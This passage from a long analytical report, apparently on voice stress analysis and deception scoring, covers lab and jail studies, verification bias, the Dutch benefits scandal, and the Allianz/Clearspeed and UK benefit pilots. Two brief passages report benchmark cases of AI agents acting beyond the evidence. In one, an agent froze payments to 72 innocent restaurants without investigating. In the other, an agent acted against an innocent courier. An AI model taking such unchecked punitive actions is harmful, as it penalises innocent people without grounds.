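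Cigna's undated web page *Mental Health and Stress* lists the test among the company's stress tools, but it is unclear whether Cigna still offers it. The result applies to one product from 2021, not to voice models in general, though it shows that a large training set guarantees little.

### From stress to lying

Suppose that 60% of lying claimants are tense, and so are 30% of honest ones. Even a perfect stress detector would flag liars at only twice the rate of honest claimants. Now suppose, more realistically, that the detector flags 70% of tense claimants and 30% of calm ones. It would flag 54% of liars (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) and 42% of honest claimants (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3), so the likelihood ratio would drop from 2 to about 1.3. These figures are invented, but they show how a moderately accurate stress detector and a moderate link between stress and lying can combine to give a very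 weak test for lying.

Voice stress analysis products are meant to detect lying from a person's voice. One of the best known is the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), which its manufacturer, the National Institute for Truth Verification, sells to police departments. According to the theory described in *Evaluation of the NITV CVSA* (Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues, 2008), the muscles that control the voice have a natural "microtremor" that adds an inaudible modulation to speech. Stress is said to suppress the tremor, which removes the modulation and changes the trace on the operator's chart from a rough triangle to a rough block. The operator takes this "blocking" as a sign of stress, and therefore possibly of deception.

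The Israeli company Nemesysco claims that its layered voice analysis (LVA) software detects stress and deception separately, along with many other states, including physical attraction. *Stress and Deception in Speech* (Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues, 2009) reports that the training materials refer to "8000 mathematical algorithms" and "129 voice frequencies". Harnsberger had completed the manufacturer's training and been certified, but the team still could not work out what acoustic information the software uses. A buyer in the same position has to judge the product by its results.

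### Tests with known lies

To test both products, University of Florida researchers needed recordings of people who were definitely lying and stressed. They recruited volunteers with strong views on subjects such as religion or gun control and had them make statements that sharply contradicted those views. The volunteers believed their peers would see and hear them, and in some recordings they also faced electric shocks. The researchers kept only the 48 people whose average stress, measured by pulse, skin conductance and two questionnaires, had more than doubled. They then extracted neutral passages from the recordings so that the lie could not be identified from the words.

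Neither the Florida examiners nor the sellers' own experts knew which recordings were which. The easiest comparison set lies under high stress against truthful statements under low stress:

| Device and examiners | Lies flagged | Truthful statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CVSA, Florida team | 64% | 62% |
| CVSA, manufacturer's operators | 65% | 70% |
| LVA, Florida team | 50% | 60% |
| LVA, seller's instructors | 52% | 40% |

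The best result, from the LVA instructors, has a likelihood ratio of 1.3. In two of the other three rows, the examiners flagged truthful statements more often than lies. Across all the comparisons, which also covered stress without deception and deception without stress, CVSA examiners had hit rates of 52% to 65% and false-alarm rates of 52% to 70%. For LVA, hit rates were 42% to 56% and false-alarm rates were 40% to 65%.

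The devices failed at the first step, detecting stress from the voice. LVA's manual sets a cut-off of 35 for its measure of emotional stress, but the stressed recordings averaged 34 and the unstressed ones 36. Kappen and colleagues' results suggest that speech contains usable information about stress, so the problem may be how these products analyze it.

Defenders of voice stress analysis argue that people in a laboratory have too little to lose to feel the stress the devices are meant to detect. Harnsberger and colleagues reply that if the recordings contained no real stress, the devices should have flagged almost nothing. Instead, LVA flagged about half of the truthful and unstressed samples. This answers the objection for false alarms, but it cannot show how many lies the devices would catch when a prison sentence is at stake. The CVSA and LVA tests also used the same pool of recordings,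 so they do not independently confirm each other.

### The jail study

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, paid for a test in a setting where people did have something to lose. For *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (2007), Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues interviewed 319 men who had arrived at the Oklahoma County jail within the past day. They asked the men about recent use of five drugs and compared their answers with urine tests. Both manufacturers had approved the questions.

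Averaged over the five drugs, the devices flagged 15% of the lies and 8.5% of the truthful answers, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. For most of the drugs, though, chance could explain the difference. LVA did better on average, flagging 21% of the lies and 5% of the truthful answers, compared with 8% and 10% for CVSA. But LVA's advantage depends heavily on opiates and PCP, which very few men lied about.

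The researchers also had two groups of people read the output independently. One group was the interviewers, who had completed the usual week of training. The other was experts from the two companies. Here are the results with the answers about all five drugs pooled, which is why they differ from the averages above:

| Device and reader | Lies flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Likelihood ratio |
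|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA, interviewers | 16 of 81 (20%) | 78 of 763 (10%) | 1.9 |
| CVSA, company expert | 7 of 36 (19%) | 102 of 379 (27%) | 0.7 |
| LVA, interviewers | 10 of 67 (15%) | 32 of 667 (5%) | 3.1 |
| LVA, company experts | 3 of 68 (4%) | 45 of 668 (7%) | 0.7 |

The experts did worse than the beginners with both devices, possibly because the interviewers had met the arrestees and could have picked up clues from the conversation. Harnsberger and colleagues similarly suggest that field successes with LVA may reflect an interrogator's skill more than the software. A buyer who watches a convincing demonstration should therefore ask whether the operator could hear what the person was saying.

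The two groups also disagreed about which answers were deceptive. The correlation between their judgements ranged from 0.11 to 0.52, depending on the device and the drug, while Damphousse and colleagues had expected it to be more than 0.80. The CVSA expert declined to judge about half of the charts because of a fault in the signal.

Averaged over the five drugs, the devices classified 84.7% of answers correctly, a figure from the same report that a seller could quote instead. But about 90% of the pooled answers were truthful, so someone who ignored the device and believed everybody would have been right more often. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008), a summary of the study, puts the accuracy at about 50% because it gives equal weight to catching lies and to clearing honest people.

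The CVSA used in the jail was a 1997 version. A current product might do better, but it is up to the seller to show that. According to Walker's *A Guilty Voice*, some people in US law enforcement still believe in the device. Insurers have also used voice analysis on their customers, and the UK government has piloted it on people claiming benefits.

### Why a device that does not work may still produce confessions

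Damphousse and colleagues had data from a similar, earlier survey at the same jail that didn't use voice analysis. In that survey, 49 of the 122 men who tested positive for a drug had denied using any (40%). In the voice study, interviewers told the men that a computer program would detect deceptive answers, and only 30 of the 215 who tested positive denied drug use (14%). Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect. People answer more honestly when they believe someone can check their answers, whether or not the check works.

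The comparison has weaknesses. The two groups were different men, interviewed about three years apart and not randomly assigned. The earlier interview took 20 minutes and the later one took five. Men in both studies also knew that they would take a urine test, which might expose them regardless of the computer. Denials fell from 33% to 11% among marijuana users but only from 52% to 46% among cocaine users, so the effect may be smaller when people have more to hide.

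There is similar evidence for the polygraph. POST's *Detecting Deception* (2011), a briefing from the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes a pilot with sex offenders who volunteered for testing. Of those who took polygraph tests, 70% disclosed information relevant to their supervision, compared with 14% of those who did not. Nobody knew whether some of the disclosures were false. The National Institute of Justice also mentions reports of false confessions during investigations that used voice stress analysis.

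If the effect is real, an organisation could save money even with a device that gives random results. That would justify warning people that the device checks their answers, but it wouldn't justify believing the flags. Believing in the device also creates a problem, since an honest person may worry that it will make a mistake. POST notes that awareness of being tested can cause anxiety and influence the result. Any deterrent effect may also fade as people learn how poorly the device performs.

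Voice analysis cannot deter callers from lying if they do not know about it. It works over the telephone, and POST reports that an insurer may tell callers only that it may record the call for training or monitoring. In that case, the insurer depends entirely on the accuracy of the flags.

An insurer can run an experiment to find out whether its savings come from detecting lies or deterring them. It tells all callers in the trial that software will analyse their voices, then randomly assigns real scores to half of them and made-up scores to the other half, without telling staff which are which. If both groups withdraw or correct the same number of false claims, the scores add nothing. The trial should measure what callers do before any decision on the claim, because the insurer should not delay anyone's payment over a made-up score.

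### Before buying or approving a stress or deception score

- **Repeatability.** Record the same people twice within a short time and compare their scores. Running one recording through the software twice would test only the software. If staff interpret the output, have two of them do so separately.
- **Agreement with an independent measure.** Check a stress score against what people say they feel at that moment, and separately against a bodily measure from another instrument. Check a deception score against evidence that does not depend on the device, as the urine tests did in the jail. A confession that an interviewer obtained by showing someone the flag does not count.
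- **Accuracy at the real base rate.** Ask for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, then apply them to the people the system will screen. If 50 of 1,000 claimants are lying, a device with the average rates from the jail would flag about 8 of the liars and 81 honest people.
- **Tests that the seller did not run.** POST found that peer-reviewed papers put voice analysis at about chance level, while companies' marketing material gave different estimates. The seller's experts may operate the device, as they did in Florida, but someone else should choose the recordings, keep the answers secret and publish the result.

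## Tracing the handoff and calculating the error

A voice model can pass all those tests and still lead to bad decisions, because the tests check the score but not how other systems use it. An auditor has to trace the handoffs to find that out.

The simplest place to start is a decision that affected somebody, such as the hold on the driver's claim. The auditor finds the rule that held it, then the field the rule reads, then the program that writes the field, and continues until the records lead to the recording of the driver's call or end. At each handoff, the auditor notes what came in, what went out and what each was called. If the records don't lead back to the recording, the insurer cannot justify the hold, even if the driver was lying.

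The auditor then searches for every program that reads the "high deception risk" field. The renewal pricing system also reads it, which tracing back from a held claim would never reveal.

### Six places where doubt is lost

1. A threshold turns a score into a yes or a no, which hides how close the score was to the cut-off. Cut-offs also go out of date. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by Google engineers, point out that people often set them by hand, so a new version of the model can make an old cut-off wrong.
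2. A new name changes the subject, as when "stressed" becomes "high deception risk". An auditor can compare the name of each output with the name of the field that receives it, and ask for evidence wherever the two differ. Here the insurer would need to show how often stressed claimants lie, compared with calm ones.
3. Storage drops the date and the source. Sculley and colleagues criticise the habit of keeping a prediction as a bare number, with no information about which model produced it or how to use it. A year later, nobody can tell whether the label in the driver's file came from a voice model or from an investigator who had seen forged receipts.
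4. Copies reach systems that the model's maker does not know about. Sculley and colleagues call these systems "undeclared consumers". One team writes its predictions to a file or a log, and other teams start using them without telling anyone, since engineers near a deadline tend to take whatever signal is easiest to get. Even an improvement can then do damage. If the voice model has been scoring everyone too high and the pricing system has adjusted for that, a corrected model will make the prices wrong overnight, and the voice team won't know whom to warn.
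5. A new model learns from the old one's output. If the insurer trains a fraud model on past claims files, "high deception risk" may become one of its inputs, or even the answer it learns to predict. In the second case, the old guess has become ground truth.
6. Investigators check only the people whom the system flagged, so the fraud that it missed stays out of the records.

### How a Dutch office labelled people's intentions

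Several of these losses occurred together at the Dutch tax authority, without any emotion recognition. People who had to repay benefits could ask for a personal payment plan based on what they could afford. They could not get one if the debt was due to "intent or gross negligence", a label that describes a state of mind. *Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), by the government's internal auditor, Auditdienst Rijk, reconstructs how staff applied the label.

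Usually, a debt above a certain amount only triggered an assessment of the case. In February 2016, however, managers wanted to clear a backlog. From 10 to 22 February, staff treated everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit for a single year as being to blame, and gave them the label without any further assessment.

About 990 people received the label in those 13 days. For about 920 of them, the only recorded reason was "MT besluit februari 2016", meaning a management team decision. The note contains no evidence about any of these people, but staff had added it to make the cases recognisable, and five years later the auditors used it to count them. The auditors found hardly any documents explaining the limits used before 2016.

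Automation spread similar judgements further. From March 2015, a program sent letters summarising people's debts to their debt counsellors. If a debt exceeded a limit, or the file contained a note about fraud, the program added grounds for refusing to cooperate, such as that the person had not acted in good faith. The limit was €3,000 in March, €7,500 from April and €10,000 from June, so a €5,000 debt could lead to a finding of bad faith in March but not in April. In July 2018 the rules changed so that blame alone could no longer decide a case, but nobody updated the program. The tax authority has since begun to analyse about 400,000 of these letters.

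In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2020), the minister responsible for benefits, acknowledged that staff had often applied the label to parents who should not be regarded as fraudsters. Some parents also seemed to have been accused of fraud in debt counselling without ever having the label. The automatic letters may explain this, because the program applied its own limits.

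The tax authority also kept a list of about a quarter of a million possible fraudsters. According to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*, an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on it, nobody could get off it, and many employees could see it. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million over the list. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* attributes €750,000 of that to incorrect and obsolete information and €250,000 to keeping the information far too long.

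### What one flag is worth

The following figures are invented to compare these losses. An insurer receives 10,000 claims, 5% of them fraudulent. As before, 60% of the fraudulent claimants and 30% of the honest ones are stressed. This time the insurer has a better stress detector. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, so it flags 80% of stressed callers and mistakenly flags 20% of the others.

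| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 500 | 9,500 |
| Stressed | 300 | 2,850 |
| Not stressed | 200 | 6,650 |
| Stressed and flagged (80%) | 240 | 2,280 |
| Not stressed but flagged (20%) | 40 | 1,330 |
| All flagged | 280 | 3,610 |

The detector flags 3,890 people, of whom 280 (7.2%) are committing fraud, compared with 5% of all callers. If the insurer holds every flagged claim, 93% of the people whose payments it delays are honest. It also pays 220 of the 500 fraudulent claims because the detector did not flag those callers.

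The likelihood ratio gives the same answer and is easier to reuse when the base rate changes. The detector flags 56% of fraudulent claimants (280 of 500) and 38% of honest ones (3,610 of 9,500), so the ratio is 0.56 / 0.38, or about 1.47. A base rate of 5% means 500 fraudulent claims to 9,500 honest ones, or odds of 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by 1.47, making them 1.47 to 19, which is a probability of 1.47 / (1.47 + 19), or 7.2%. If a fifth of all claims were fraudulent, the odds would start at 1 to 4, and the same flag would raise the probability from 20% to 27%.

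Suppose the downstream system receives the word "stressed" and treats it as fact. Among people who really are stressed, 300 of 3,150 (9.5%) are committing fraud. The system applies this figure to everyone flagged, although only 2,520 of the 3,890 flagged people (65%) are stressed. If it instead receives the word "deceptive" and treats that as fact, it takes the question of fraud as already settled for everyone flagged.

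| What the downstream system takes as fact | Probability of fraud it uses | Frauds it expects among 3,890 flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flagged the call | 7.2% | 280 |
| The claimant is stressed | 9.5% | 370 |
| The claimant is deceptive | 100% | 3,890 |

Dropping the uncertainty about stress makes the estimate about a third too high, while renaming stress as deception makes it almost 14 times too high. An auditor with little time should therefore look for renamed fields before checking how scores were rounded.

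AI agents can also infer a bad intention from a real pattern without enough evidence. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests them on the records of a simulated food-delivery company, where the researchers know who is cheating. In one task, 98 restaurants had unusual refunds. At 26 of them, groups of customers were committing refund fraud. The other 72 had sloppy kitchens, and their regular customers had complained once or twice and kept ordering. At its extra-high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished the restaurants with fraud from those with sloppy kitchens. At the next setting down, it found the same 98 restaurants but froze payments to all of them without investigating further.

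### When one flag becomes two records

Suppose the insurer copies the driver's label into a fraud register, where it appears as "suspicion noted". A fraud-scoring system then reads both the claims file and the register. The register entry contains no new information, so the probability of fraud for a flagged caller is still 7.2%.

A system that treats the two records as independent applies the likelihood ratio twice. Multiplying 1.47 by itself gives about 2.17, which raises the odds to 2.17 to 19 and the probability to 10.3%. If the system also takes each record as proof of stress, it multiplies 2 by 2, giving odds of 4 to 19 and a probability of 17.4%. Making the same mistakes with five copies from one phone call would give 63%.

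The figure of 10.3% cannot be right, because knowing for certain that a caller is stressed would justify only a 9.5% probability of fraud, and no number of stress flags can justify more. This limit applies even to two detectors that make their mistakes independently. They would both flag a caller in 64% of cases where the caller is stressed and 4% where the caller is not, which works out at 40% of fraudulent claimants and 22% of honest ones. When both flag a caller, the likelihood ratio is about 1.8 and the probability of fraud is 8.7%. The second flag makes it more certain that the caller is stressed but adds no evidence about the cause.

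A model trained on files that already contained both records could avoid this error by learning that the second adds nothing. The risk is higher with hand-written rules that add points for each warning, or when someone starts copying the records after the model has been trained. An auditor can look for copies by checking how often two records differ. Two separate detectors like the insurer's would give different results on about 32% of calls, so if two fields never differ, one is almost certainly a copy of the other.

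### Checking only the people the system flagged

Suppose the insurer investigates all 3,890 flagged claims, finds all 280 frauds among them, and pays the other 6,110 claims without investigation. Every known fraud in its records was flagged, so the detector appears to have caught 100% of frauds when it actually caught 56%.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, and machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called selective labels, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains. When people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive test, leaving out those who don't get it makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*.

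Checking a few unflagged people does not help if the insurer then miscalculates the error rate. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example from cancer screening. Of 500 patients scanned, 100 have abnormal results. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find 5. Counting only patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans. If the biopsied patients were typical of their groups, there would be about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, and the scan would have caught only 57%.

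The insurer could do the same by investigating a random tenth of its unflagged claims. It would expect to find about 22 frauds among 611 claims, and multiplying by ten would give the correct total of 220. But it might easily find 13 or 31 by chance, which would put the detector's estimated sensitivity anywhere from 47% to 68%. The cancer-screening paper's simulations showed that statistical corrections are inadequate when they rely on few missed cases, so a small spot check is not enough.

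Some outcomes remain unknown even for flagged people. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of defendants who are denied bail and might never have reoffended. An insurer has a similar problem when an honest claimant gets tired of waiting and drops a held claim. If the insurer counts the dropped claim as prevented fraud, its own delay makes the detector look more accurate.

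Police in the United States have relied on flawed studies of whether specially trained officers can tell, by examining drivers, if drugs have impaired them. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation*, reviewed the three studies that American courts hear about most often. In two of them, only people whom the officers had flagged took a blood or urine test, so the studies could not count the impaired drivers whom the officers had missed. One of the two highlighted that laboratory analysis supported 83.5% of the officers' decisions, but the officers had correctly predicted the laboratory's findings for only 43% of subjects. The officers could also ask drivers what they had taken, and Kane estimated that up to 64% of the drug predictions in that study may have followed a confession.

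The studies also describe drivers who test positive for drugs as impaired. Traces of some drugs stay in the body for days, so a positive test does not prove that the driver was impaired at the time.

### Training the next model on past decisions

Selective checking becomes a bigger problem when the insurer uses the results to update its fraud model. Many insurers rank claims by predicted fraud and investigate only those at the top of the list. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated this with claims that had two characteristics. The two were equally good signs of fraud, but the model's starting estimate gave the first twice as much weight as the second.

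The simulated insurer always investigated the claim with the highest score, so it saw only claims that were extreme on both characteristics. After 1,000 investigations it had learned how often such claims were fraudulent, but it could not tell how much each characteristic contributed, and its estimates of those contributions settled on the wrong values. Under a second strategy, it chose claims at random, with higher-scoring claims more likely to be chosen, and its estimates settled on the right values. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this strategy always works, and a test on real claims would need a sample that an insurer had investigated at random.

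An insurer that investigates only tense callers has the same problem, because it will never learn what calm fraudsters have in common.

In a more extreme case from *Argo-Bench*, the delivery company's automatic risk engine warned 659 couriers in the first half of the year and later removed 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. Anyone who checked only the removals would have found the engine 98% accurate. But 254 of the 456 couriers it warned but didn't remove were also thieves, so it removed fewer than half of the thieves it had warned.

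The task was to find the thieves among 308 couriers whom the engine had warned in the second half of the year but never removed. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, built classifiers that learned mainly from the engine's past decisions. Tested against labels of the same kind, they reached an AUC of .932, meaning they would rank a courier labelled as a thief above one labelled as honest about 93% of the time. Astra then acted against only one courier, who was not among the 78 thieves it was supposed to find. The classifiers had learned to recognise thieves the engine could already catch, but the 308 couriers were by definition ones it had not caught.

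The prompt was part of the cause, because it included advice to use the engine's history as a guide. With a shorter prompt that left out this advice and some other details, Astra used evidence from the deliveries. It caught 40 of the 78 thieves and removed no innocent couriers. An organisation that tells its developers to use past fraud decisions as training labels gives them much the same advice as the longer prompt.

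### How much of the error starts upstream

Few studies measure how many of a chain's final errors come from its first stage. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and Sun, 2026) measures this for a chain of three text classifiers. The first decides whether a tweet is offensive, the second whether an offensive tweet has a target, and the third what kind of target it is. If the first misses an offensive tweet, the other two never run, so they cannot correct the mistake.

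The chain got all three answers right for 71.7% of the 1,321 tweets. Ren and colleagues report that errors in the first stage made up 19.6% of all final errors.

The 19.6% figure does not fit the paper's other results. The first classifier's F1 score on these tweets was about .77, which implies it misclassified roughly a fifth of them. Each of those mistakes makes the final answer wrong. Since the whole chain was wrong about only 28% of tweets, the first stage should account for around 70% of the errors. Perhaps 19.6% is a share of all the tweets, or covers only some kinds of first-stage mistake. Anyone who receives a figure like this from a vendor should ask what it is a percentage of.

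A second measurement comes from *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers. One stage of the process used to build it settles disagreements between reviewers and authors, using output from an earlier stage. The later stage erred 31% of the time when that output was clean and 47% of the time when it was faulty. Yet faulty output accounted for only 16% of the later stage's errors, because it was uncommon. An auditor needs both the error rates and the share, since upstream errors can make later errors much more likely in the cases they affect and still explain few of the errors overall.

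The balance can differ in longer chains. In *LongDS-Bench* by Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), long-horizon errors made up 52% to 69% of AI agents' failures in long data analyses. These errors include sensible steps that start from an earlier wrong result.

The insurer's invented figures can be broken down the same way. Of the 3,610 honest claimants who were flagged, 1,330 were not stressed, so the voice model was wrong about them. The other 2,280 (63%) were stressed, as the model had inferred, and the mistake was treating their stress as a sign of fraud.

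A perfect stress detector would clear the 1,330, but it would also flag 570 honest, stressed callers whom the old detector had missed. The insurer would still flag 2,850 honest people, only about a fifth fewer than before.

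## Insurance and benefit claims

An insurer in the UK, more than 20 British councils and the US state of Michigan have used software to help identify dishonest claimants. The insurer and the councils analysed people's voices. Michigan compared records and sent questionnaires, and it treated a failure to reply as a sign of fraud.

| | Allianz UK | British councils | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the software infer? | Risk, from the sound of a "yes" or "no" | Risk of an untruthful answer, from stress in the voice | Intent to defraud, from mismatched records and unanswered questionnaires |
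| Who or what received the result? | A claims handler | The operator on the call | The agency's own penalty and collection process |
| What happened next? | Payment, or referral to a specialist team | A fast track, or further checks | A fraud finding, with repayment and a penalty |
| What counted as success? | Fraud identified, faster payment, few complaints | Money saved, and later the results of follow-up checks | Penalties collected, until the state reviewed the findings |

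### Allianz and Clearspeed

In April 2024, Allianz announced that its UK personal lines business, which insures individuals, would use voice analysis from the American company Clearspeed to detect more fraud and speed up genuine claims. Matt Cox, Allianz's chief claims officer, described the process at a London conference (Curtis, 2026, *Chief claims officer lifts the lid on how Allianz caught £93m*). Allianz directs customers to ring an automated line, whether they claim by phone, email or online. They answer some questions, and the software analyses how their answers sound. The claims handler is then told either to pay the claim or to refer it to a specialist team.

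Customers answer only "yes" or "no". *Manjit Rana* (2025), an Insurance Times interview with a Clearspeed executive, gives examples of what the line might ask about a stolen car, such as whether the customer knows where it is, whether the keys are in it and whether it was seriously damaged in the week before the theft. Rana says the software detects something similar to the fight-or-flight response, which occurs when someone lies. Clearspeed calls the result "risk".

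This is the same inference from stress to lying, described in vaguer terms. Older voice products performed poorly. That does not prove that Clearspeed's fails too, but a buyer needs evidence that it can distinguish a nervous customer who left her keys in the car from one who secretly sold the car.

Clearspeed has claimed an accuracy of 97%, based on a US defence study that does not seem to be public. Without the study, a buyer cannot tell what the figure means. If it means that the tool catches 97% of dishonest claimants and clears 97% of honest ones, that would be far better than any result from the independent tests of voice analysis described earlier. Even then, if 5% of 10,000 claims were fraudulent, Allianz would refer 485 dishonest claimants and 285 honest ones to its specialists, so more than a third of those referred would be innocent.

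According to Fox Business' *Marine veteran turns Iraq War lessons into fraud-fighting tech*, Clearspeed screened 715 Afghan commando recruits in less than 20 hours in 2018, and several of those it flagged as high-risk later deserted. The article gives neither the number of recruits flagged nor the number of desertions among the rest, so readers can't tell whether flagged recruits deserted at a higher rate. Desertion also doesn't show that a recruit lied in the interview, since he might have answered honestly and lost heart a year later. There seems to be no public audit or court ruling from 2025 or 2026 on voice analysis in insurance claims or underwriting.

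### What Allianz counts as success

The figure most often linked to the tool, £92.6 million, is the value of all the fraud that Allianz UK identified in the first half of 2025, across more than 15,800 cases in personal, commercial and specialty insurance. Cox said that Clearspeed had found some of it earlier than other checks would have, and had identified "a large proportion of fraud" that other techniques would have missed. Curtis reports no figure for how much was found earlier or how much would have been missed.

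Later coverage left out that context. Fox Business presented Allianz's company-wide total of £92.6 million alongside the statement that executives credited Clearspeed as central to their strategy. In the same article, the US congressman Pat Harrigan treated the total as evidence for the product, saying that if such tools "can help Allianz identify nearly $100 million in fraud", they might also be useful against benefit fraud, in vetting visa applicants and at the border.

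Cox also told the conference that a number of people "self-select out" partway through a claim because they recognise that Allianz has made the environment difficult. Some are probably fraudsters, as the bogus pipeline effect would predict. Others may have found the missing ring, decided that a small claim was not worth the trouble or disliked having a machine judge their voice. An insurer could find out why people withdrew by contacting a random sample of them and offering to process their claims in the ordinary way. Until then, it should record the claims as "withdrawn, reason unknown".

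Complaints are a better sign of how customers feel about the call. Over a year, customers objected to the technology in 0.1% of the claims that went through it. This suggests few people mind answering the questions, but it doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong. Customers the tool has wrongly flagged may not know why their claims are slow, and those who drop out may not bother to complain.

Many of these decisions at Allianz had depended on the experience of individual handlers, who were now expected to rely on the tool. Cox recalled telling them, "you don't know how it works, but you need to trust it". Allianz let staff experiment with the tool and ran trials within particular teams. Those trials may have produced good evidence, and publishing them would help other buyers. But a handler who does not know how the tool works cannot tell when a bad line or a sore throat might have affected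 the result.

### Clearspeed's defence

Rana compares the tool to an airport metal detector. A beep does not stop anyone from flying, and without the machine, staff would have to search everybody. The comparison has some merit. In a case study from Clearspeed, Ben Fletcher, Allianz's director of financial crime for personal lines, reports a "significant uplift" in how quickly the insurer could settle genuine claims. Most claimants are honest and want their money soon. If the tool flags an honest claimant, the harm is small as long as a specialist reviews the claim promptly and with an open mind.

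Whether that happens depends on the insurer. Cox admitted that Allianz had not fully appreciated how much extra work the tool would send to its fraud teams, and said it had needed to staff them to avoid a bottleneck. The check also differs from an airport search, which quickly shows whether a passenger is carrying metal, because a specialist may never learn whether a customer lied. Rana says that customers can face further investigation for not wanting to submit a voice recording. An insurer that adopts this rule needs an exception for people who cannot speak or have trouble using a phone.

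The metal detector comparison also covers only the people who set off the alarm. If the result is low risk, the claim "can just be paid", as Cox put it, so the tool comes close to making the decision. That is good for honest customers, but unless Allianz investigates a random sample of the claims the tool clears, it will not know how much fraud the tool misses.

Another part of the defence is that Clearspeed collects no data on language or accent. Rana says such data might introduce bias. Not collecting it prevents some crude profiling, such as extra checks on people from a particular part of the country. However, voices vary with age, sex and illness, and software can make more mistakes about one group without any record of who belongs to it. To rule this out, somebody has to compare false-flag rates across groups, which requires demographic data for at least a test sample.

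In May 2021, Lemonade, an American insurer that takes claims by video, wrote on Twitter that its AI could pick up "non-verbal cues" of fraud in customers' videos. After a public outcry, it deleted the posts and called the phrase a bad choice of words. It said it used facial recognition to catch people who claimed under several identities, and did not let AI reject claims automatically. The two descriptions call for very different evidence, because an insurer can check whether two videos show the same person, whereas a "non-verbal cue" suggests a guess about honesty. Customers had to rely on the company to tell them which description was right.

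### A trust signal that never switches off

In September 2026, Clearspeed proposed a much larger role for this kind of inference. *New Research Examines Insurance's Verification Gap Amid Rapid AI Adoption* (Lemoine, 2026) announces a report that the company commissioned from Sabine VanderLinden, an insurance consultant. VanderLinden recommends a "Trust Intelligence Layer", a continuous risk indicator used throughout a customer's dealings with an insurer. It would clear most people quickly and flag the exceptions for human attention. According to the announcement, it would inform decisions rather than make them, leave an audit trail and need no demographic or historical information about the person.

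The same report expects that by 2030, customers' AI agents will often deal with insurers' AI agents, with no human involved in routine business. It argues that insurers will need an auditable way to determine whether they can trust what a person has said before automated systems act on it.

These two ideas fit together badly. "Informs rather than decides" works as a safeguard when a claims handler reads the signal, because the handler can ask a question or disregard it. When software reads the signal, the safeguard depends entirely on the rule written for that software. If the rule is to hold every claim with a low trust score, the system is making a decision, whatever the vendor calls the score. A continuous indicator might also carry the result of one tense phone call into the customer's next claim, as the "high deception risk" label did for the driver.

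The report responds to a real problem, since AI has made it much easier to fake photographs, documents and voices. VanderLinden's team searched 76 filings by 49 insurers and reinsurers and found no mention of synthetic media or voice cloning. But an insurer can test whether a photograph is fake by examining it, without inferring the customer's state of mind.

FF News' *Clearspeed Partners with 1st Central to Transform Its Insurance Claims Experience* reports that a second UK insurer has adopted the technology for some motor claims. Rana says Clearspeed is also discussing whether a questionnaire could replace telematics devices, which record how people drive. Customers would answer questions about speeding or using a phone at the wheel. A telematics device measures speed directly, so the questionnaire would replace a measurement with an inference about whether someone is telling the truth.

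### The British benefit pilots

Allianz used to be sceptical of voice analysis. In 2011, POST reported that the insurer had considered an earlier generation of the technology for motor claims and decided that it was less cost-effective than conventional methods. Allianz was also concerned that customers would feel automatically under suspicion. By then, the UK government had spent three years testing voice analysis on benefit claimants.

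The government's version was called voice risk analysis. It combined a scripted interview with software from Nemesysco, whose layered voice analysis did so poorly in the Florida and jail tests. Harrow, in London, began the first pilot in May 2007. Six more councils joined later that year, and a larger second phase began in 2008. For Adams, Oldfield and colleagues (2010), in *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots*, researchers interviewed staff and claimants in four of the second-phase areas. The process there worked like this:

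1. The claimant filled in the usual paper form. Staff used it to select simple cases and excluded many others, including students, self-employed people and anyone who seemed vulnerable because of age, a learning disability or a mental health problem.
2. The operator phoned the claimant and asked for uncontroversial facts, such as a name and address, to give the software a baseline.
3. The operator read out questions about income, savings and the household. If the software detected a possible untruth, the operator heard a beep, but had to carry on with the script without challenging the answer.
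4. After the questions, the operator considered the beeps together with "behaviours", such as nervous laughter or playing for time, and judged the claim to be low or high risk.
5. Low-risk claims went on a fast track. High-risk claimants got a second call, a request for documents, an interview or a home visit.

The design was careful on paper. The software had a baseline for each caller, a person interpreted its output, and a flag led to more questions instead of a refusal.

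The staff had little faith in the beeps. They reported that wind, a television, a cough or the operator's own voice could set them off. They ranked the phone conversation as the most helpful in identifying ineligible claims, followed by the script, the behaviours and finally the software. Many liked the speed of the new system. In Aberdeen, the fastest claim took 23 minutes from the call to completion, compared with six to eight weeks under the old system.

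That improvement cannot be credited to the software, because staff had chosen claims they already thought were legitimate, and a phone call replaced weeks of letters. In Coventry, benefits officers outside the pilot noticed the advantage and started phoning claimants too, without any voice analysis. Allianz's faster settlements may also have another cause, because an insurer can speed up payment by paying more claims without a full check. To find out what the voice score adds, Allianz would have to compare the claims the tool clears with a random selection of claims paid equally fast.

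### What the pilots found

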